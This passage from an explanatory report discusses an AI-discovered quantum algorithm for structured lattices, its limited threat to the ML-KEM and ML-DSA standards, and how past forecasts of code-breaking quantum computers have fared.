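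The algorithm applies to structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern allows smaller encryption keys but also gives an attacker something to exploit. Such a lattice has k structured blocks of size n, and k is called its rank. For a fixed k, the running time grows as n to the power of a multiple of log n, which is called quasi-polynomial growth.

Quasi-polynomial growth is faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than exponential growth. Ignoring constant factors, as n rises from 256 to 65,536, n to the power log n (to base 2) rises from 2^64 to 2^256, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^65,536. The new algorithm is therefore far faster than any previously known one on large structured lattices of low rank.

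The algorithm is not useful for attacking the encryption now in use. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by increasing k, and the exponent of the algorithm's running time grows as a power of k. CIRG, which reviewed the work, found that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, compared with about 2^30 Toffoli gates to break RSA-2048.

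Early reactions did not fully account for the rank. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. His later update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, adds that the running time is also exponential in a power of the rank, so the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve that dependence on the rank.

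CIRG expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will threaten systems in use. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. It is nevertheless somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run.

The result matters for AI search mainly because it shows that an AI can discover a quantum algorithm with a far better running time, even on a problem that experts had studied for years. Many quantum algorithm forecasts, including that of Gundlach and colleagues, assume that the running times of known algorithms will stay the same, and the result makes that assumption less safe. Aaronson expects the method to be a significant advance for quantum algorithms in general.

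But the speedup relies on exact algebraic structure, as Shor's algorithm does. AI also improves the classical algorithms that quantum computers must beat, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. More AI research will probably improve both quantum and classical algorithms, and nobody can yet say which will gain more on problems that matter to AI developers.

### Discovery moves faster than construction

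An algorithm can spread around the world the day it is published, but building a quantum computer takes chips, lasers, wiring and months of testing. The lattice result required no quantum hardware, and its proof could be checked with software, whereas engineers have to run a new processor to find out whether its qubits work.

The physicist Bill Coish, one of the experts in the latest survey, listed obstacles for each type of machine: photonic computers lose photons, superconducting chips need better connections between them, and neutral-atom computers are slow. Ivezic quotes him as calling these limitations "primarily at the level of engineering". Coish still expected it to be 15 to 20 years before a quantum computer could break RSA.

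AI could also speed up engineering by designing components, tuning qubits and finding faults, but manufacturing and experiments still take time. It may help soonest by reducing the size of the machine required, as it did for the code-breaking circuit of Li and colleagues. The US standards agency NIST (2026) cited rapid advances in AI as a reason for cryptographers to urgently re-evaluate their projections.

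### How past forecasts have fared

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break codes have so far been much too high. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of physical qubits that leading designs need fell by a factor of about 200, though the newest designs make stronger assumptions about hardware. Over roughly the same period, Google's best-known processors went from 53 qubits to 105, with far fewer errors. Measured in qubits, most of the progress towards code-breaking has therefore come from better theoretical designs.

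This helps explain why an earlier forecast now looks too cautious. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel combined the qubit counts and error rates of existing machines into one measure and extended the trend. They assumed that exponential progress would continue, which they considered generally optimistic. They still gave less than a 5% chance that superconducting machines would demonstrate basic fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and less than 5% that any quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 before 2039.

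Google's Willow processor came close to contradicting the forecast for 2026. By early 2025, Google had published a result in which a logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one. That experiment stored information without computing on it, so whether it contradicts the forecast depends on what counts as a demonstration. The forecast for 2039 can't be judged yet, but the experts' average probability for about 2035 is already at least 28%. Nobody could have predicted, by extending hardware trends, how much smaller the required machine would become.

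The five-year periods covered by the earliest surveys have ended without a code-breaking machine, and the ten-year periods are still running. Mosca and Piani note that experts surveyed in 2019–2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than those surveyed in the next two years, so opinion has moved in both directions. They attribute the dip to tighter funding and paused research during the pandemic.

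Predictions about AI applications have more often been too optimistic. Sevilla reported that enthusiasm for quantum machine learning was already waning after results such as Tang's. He also cited John Preskill's view that 30 years was "not an unrealistic timescale" for general applications, which would put them around 2050. Quantum computers that break codes could arrive well before then, while AI systems still run their searches on classical chips.
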